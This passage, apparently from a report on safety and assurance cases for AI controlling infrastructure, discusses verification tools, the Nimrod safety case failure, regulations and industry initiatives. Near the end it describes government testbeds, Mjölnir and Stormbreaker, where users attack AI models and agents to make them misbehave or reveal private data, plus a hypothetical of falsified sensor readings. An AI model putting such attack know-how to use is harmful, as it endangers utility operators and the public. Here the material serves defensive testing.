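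The tool also can't check whether a formula expresses what the engineer meant. The published list describes one property as a guarantee that critical radiation always triggers emergency mode, but the formula next to it requires every mission to eventually reach critical radiation with the robot in emergency mode. More than nine in ten missions in this model would never encounter critical radiation, so the formula is false however well the wrapper works. The tool would rerun the wrong check after every change. SACE's claim about the intent of the requirement is supposed to catch this kind of error, and someone has to read the formula to find it.

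Yan and colleagues reduce the risk of such errors with templates. An engineer writes each requirement in restricted English, and software turns it into a formula and chooses a suitable verification tool. The results then go into the assurance case automatically. Their case studies include a robot that removes screws and adapts to new types, and a safety monitor for an underwater vehicle. If a requirement changes, someone has to rewrite it in the restricted English, but Yan and colleagues say the rest of the update can be fully automatic.

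These tools keep the case consistent with a model of the software, but neither can detect when that model no longer matches the plant, for example because a pump has worn out. For the tank, a tool could regenerate claim 1 overnight, but claim 2 would still need measurements and drills.

### Do assurance cases make systems safer?

The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. In 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, but Charles Haddon-Cave's independent review concluded that the work had become "essentially a paperwork and 'tick-box' exercise", as *Ethical Assurance* (2021) quotes it. The review also found that many of the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because the type had flown for 30 years. An operator whose AI has run for years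 without trouble could easily make the same mistake and assume that the system would recover from a failure.

*Ethical Assurance* attributes part of this failure to the culture of the organisation that produced the case. That is fair, but it doesn't fully defend the method, because a safety case should help reviewers notice when an organisation isn't looking for problems.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objects more generally that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that supports their conclusion. According to *A Methodology for Automating Assurance Case Generation* (2020), she argues that developers should instead try to show how the system can become unsafe.

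Assurance 2.0 accepts much of this criticism. Its search for defeaters is meant to make engineers look for failures, and Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest writing a countercase, which argues that the top claim is false. For the tank, someone would argue as strongly as possible that it won't recover, perhaps starting with the delayed restart and the second power cut. External reviewers help too, but they usually arrive near the end, when changes are expensive. These remedies are sensible, although the study of 19 practitioners suggests that few people use Assurance 2.0 yet.

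There is no conclusive evidence that safety cases reduce accidents. *Ethical Assurance* cites Sujan and Habli, who point out that companies develop safety cases very differently across industries such as nuclear power and aviation. This makes it hard to separate the effect of a safety case from the effect of the culture around it. A fair comparison would need similar systems developed with and without a safety case, and accidents in these industries are rare, so there would be little data to compare.

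The main argument for assurance cases is therefore that they expose gaps. When the company writes down which claim the tank's proof, the 2,000 recorded cuts and the 29 successful drills each support, it becomes obvious that the drills fall short by a factor of about 50. A report that only listed this evidence would look convincing despite the shortfall. The benefit depends on the company being willing to publish the weaker figure.

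### What authorities ask for

The nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint principles for AI in September 2024. According to Abeywickrama and colleagues, the regulators ask for assurance in proportion to the AI's autonomy and the harm a failure could cause. They also ask developers to separate the AI from the rest of the system, let people intervene, watch for drift in the AI's performance and keep the safety documentation up to date. The document offers considerations and creates no new legal duties, but nuclear operators already have to satisfy their regulators under existing law. In Britain, for example, a nuclear site licence requires them to produce safety cases.

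The European Union's AI Act, which is binding, classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Providers of such systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation and logs, allow human oversight and achieve suitable accuracy and robustness. They must also test the system against metrics and probability thresholds they defined beforehand, but the Act doesn't require a mathematical proof.

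These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July and postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to AI in infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery.

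The tank's neural network might not count as a safety component. The Act's introductory text describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure but aren't needed for it to function. The network runs the pumps in normal operation. The fallback controller does protect the tank, but it is a fixed rule and probably not AI. If the network counts, the provider can assess its own compliance without an outside body, which leaves the assurance case open to the confirmation bias that Leveson describes.

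Road vehicle regulators give the clearest ranking of evidence. United Nations Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's attention. As under the UN guidelines on virtual tests, manufacturers may use a validated simulator for supporting evidence, but not in place of the regulation's physical tests. In January 2026, a UN working party approved a broader draft regulation on automated driving that would require manufacturers to submit a safety case and monitor their vehicles in service.

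This ranking suits cars, because a test track can reproduce many dangerous situations safely. A regulator who insisted on physical tests for every claim about a grid would get results only for small disturbances.

In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies, including those of Australia, Britain and Canada, published voluntary guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The agencies advise operators to understand the risks of AI, consider whether a particular use justifies them, set up governance and testing, and keep human oversight and fail-safe mechanisms. They warn against letting large language models make safety decisions. The most relevant advice for the tank is that operations should continue safely when the AI fails, which is the purpose of the fallback controller. The guidance covers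 how operators manage AI but doesn't specify how many tests or what success rate would be enough.

American utilities have even less guidance from their state regulators. As of August 2026, no state utility commission had specifically addressed AI in utility operations, according to Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026). Only Arizona had opened a formal inquiry, asking electricity, gas and water companies how they use AI for forecasting, procurement and planning. It expected to hold a workshop in October.

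General rules still apply to AI, so a power company could face penalties if an AI's decision violates the mandatory standards of NERC, the North American grid reliability body. NERC's cybersecurity standards also require companies to control and assess changes to systems that can reach important grid equipment. According to Mondaq, this may be difficult when a supplier frequently updates an AI model. Tools that regenerate evidence could help, provided the company learns of each update before it takes effect.

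### What exists for the power sector

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a non-profit research organisation, is trying to fill this gap. In August 2026 it announced SAFERai.power, an initiative to help utilities judge whether an AI system is ready for use (EPRI, 2026). EPRI plans to produce a framework for classifying risks, templates for the evidence that suppliers and utilities should provide, and open-source software for assessments.

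So far, the initiative has members and a plan. T&D World lists 28 founding members, including NERC, the grid operators PJM and MISO, and many large utilities. Microsoft and Nvidia are also members. They sell AI products to the sector and will help write the framework that utilities will use to judge such products. Members pay $15,000 to $40,000 a year depending on size, and each is expected to contribute about 80 hours of expert time. EPRI's *SAFERai.power* says the higher fees don't buy more influence.

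The first full version of the framework and its templates for safety and reliability cases are due in months 13 to 18 of a two-year programme, or roughly the second half of 2027 if the programme began when it was announced. EPRI aims to release the complete software in 2028. None of these will be finished in time for a utility that wants to connect an AI to its equipment this year.

The plan addresses several problems that the tank's case raises. The supplier would provide evidence about the product, such as its purpose, limits and validation. The utility would provide evidence about the installation, including permissions, connections to other systems, staff training and monitoring. For the tank, the network's supplier could provide much of the evidence for claim 1, but only the water company could provide the evidence for claim 2. The planned risk file would also list events that require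 a new assessment. Safeguards would increase as a system moves from advice to supervised action and then to greater autonomy. The published plan doesn't specify how many successful recoveries a utility would need to show at each level.

The US Department of Energy's cybersecurity office (CESER) and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory launched a testbed called Mjölnir in April 2026. Utilities and suppliers can upload an AI model and attack it, for instance to make it behave incorrectly or reveal private data. According to CESER (2026), the results show how vulnerable the model is and let users compare models directly.

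For the tank, such tests could show how far an attacker would have to falsify the sensor readings before the network stopped the pumps at the wrong time. They wouldn't show whether the tank recovers, because that also depends on the pumps, the fallback controller and the length of the power cut. CESER's announcement includes no results for particular models and sets no pass mark, so each utility has to decide what result is good enough.

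Stormbreaker, which the same two organisations announced in July 2026, extends this work to language models and to agents that act through software tools. Users can make a scenario harder until the AI fails, or change one part of the set-up at a time, such as the instructions, the tools or the environment, and measure the effect. The U.S. Department of Energy points out that ordinary benchmarks change only the model, so they may not predict how a system will perform once a utility has configured it. By the same reasoning, an assurance case should include new tests when a utility gives an agent new instructions or access to another tool, even if the underlying model is the same.
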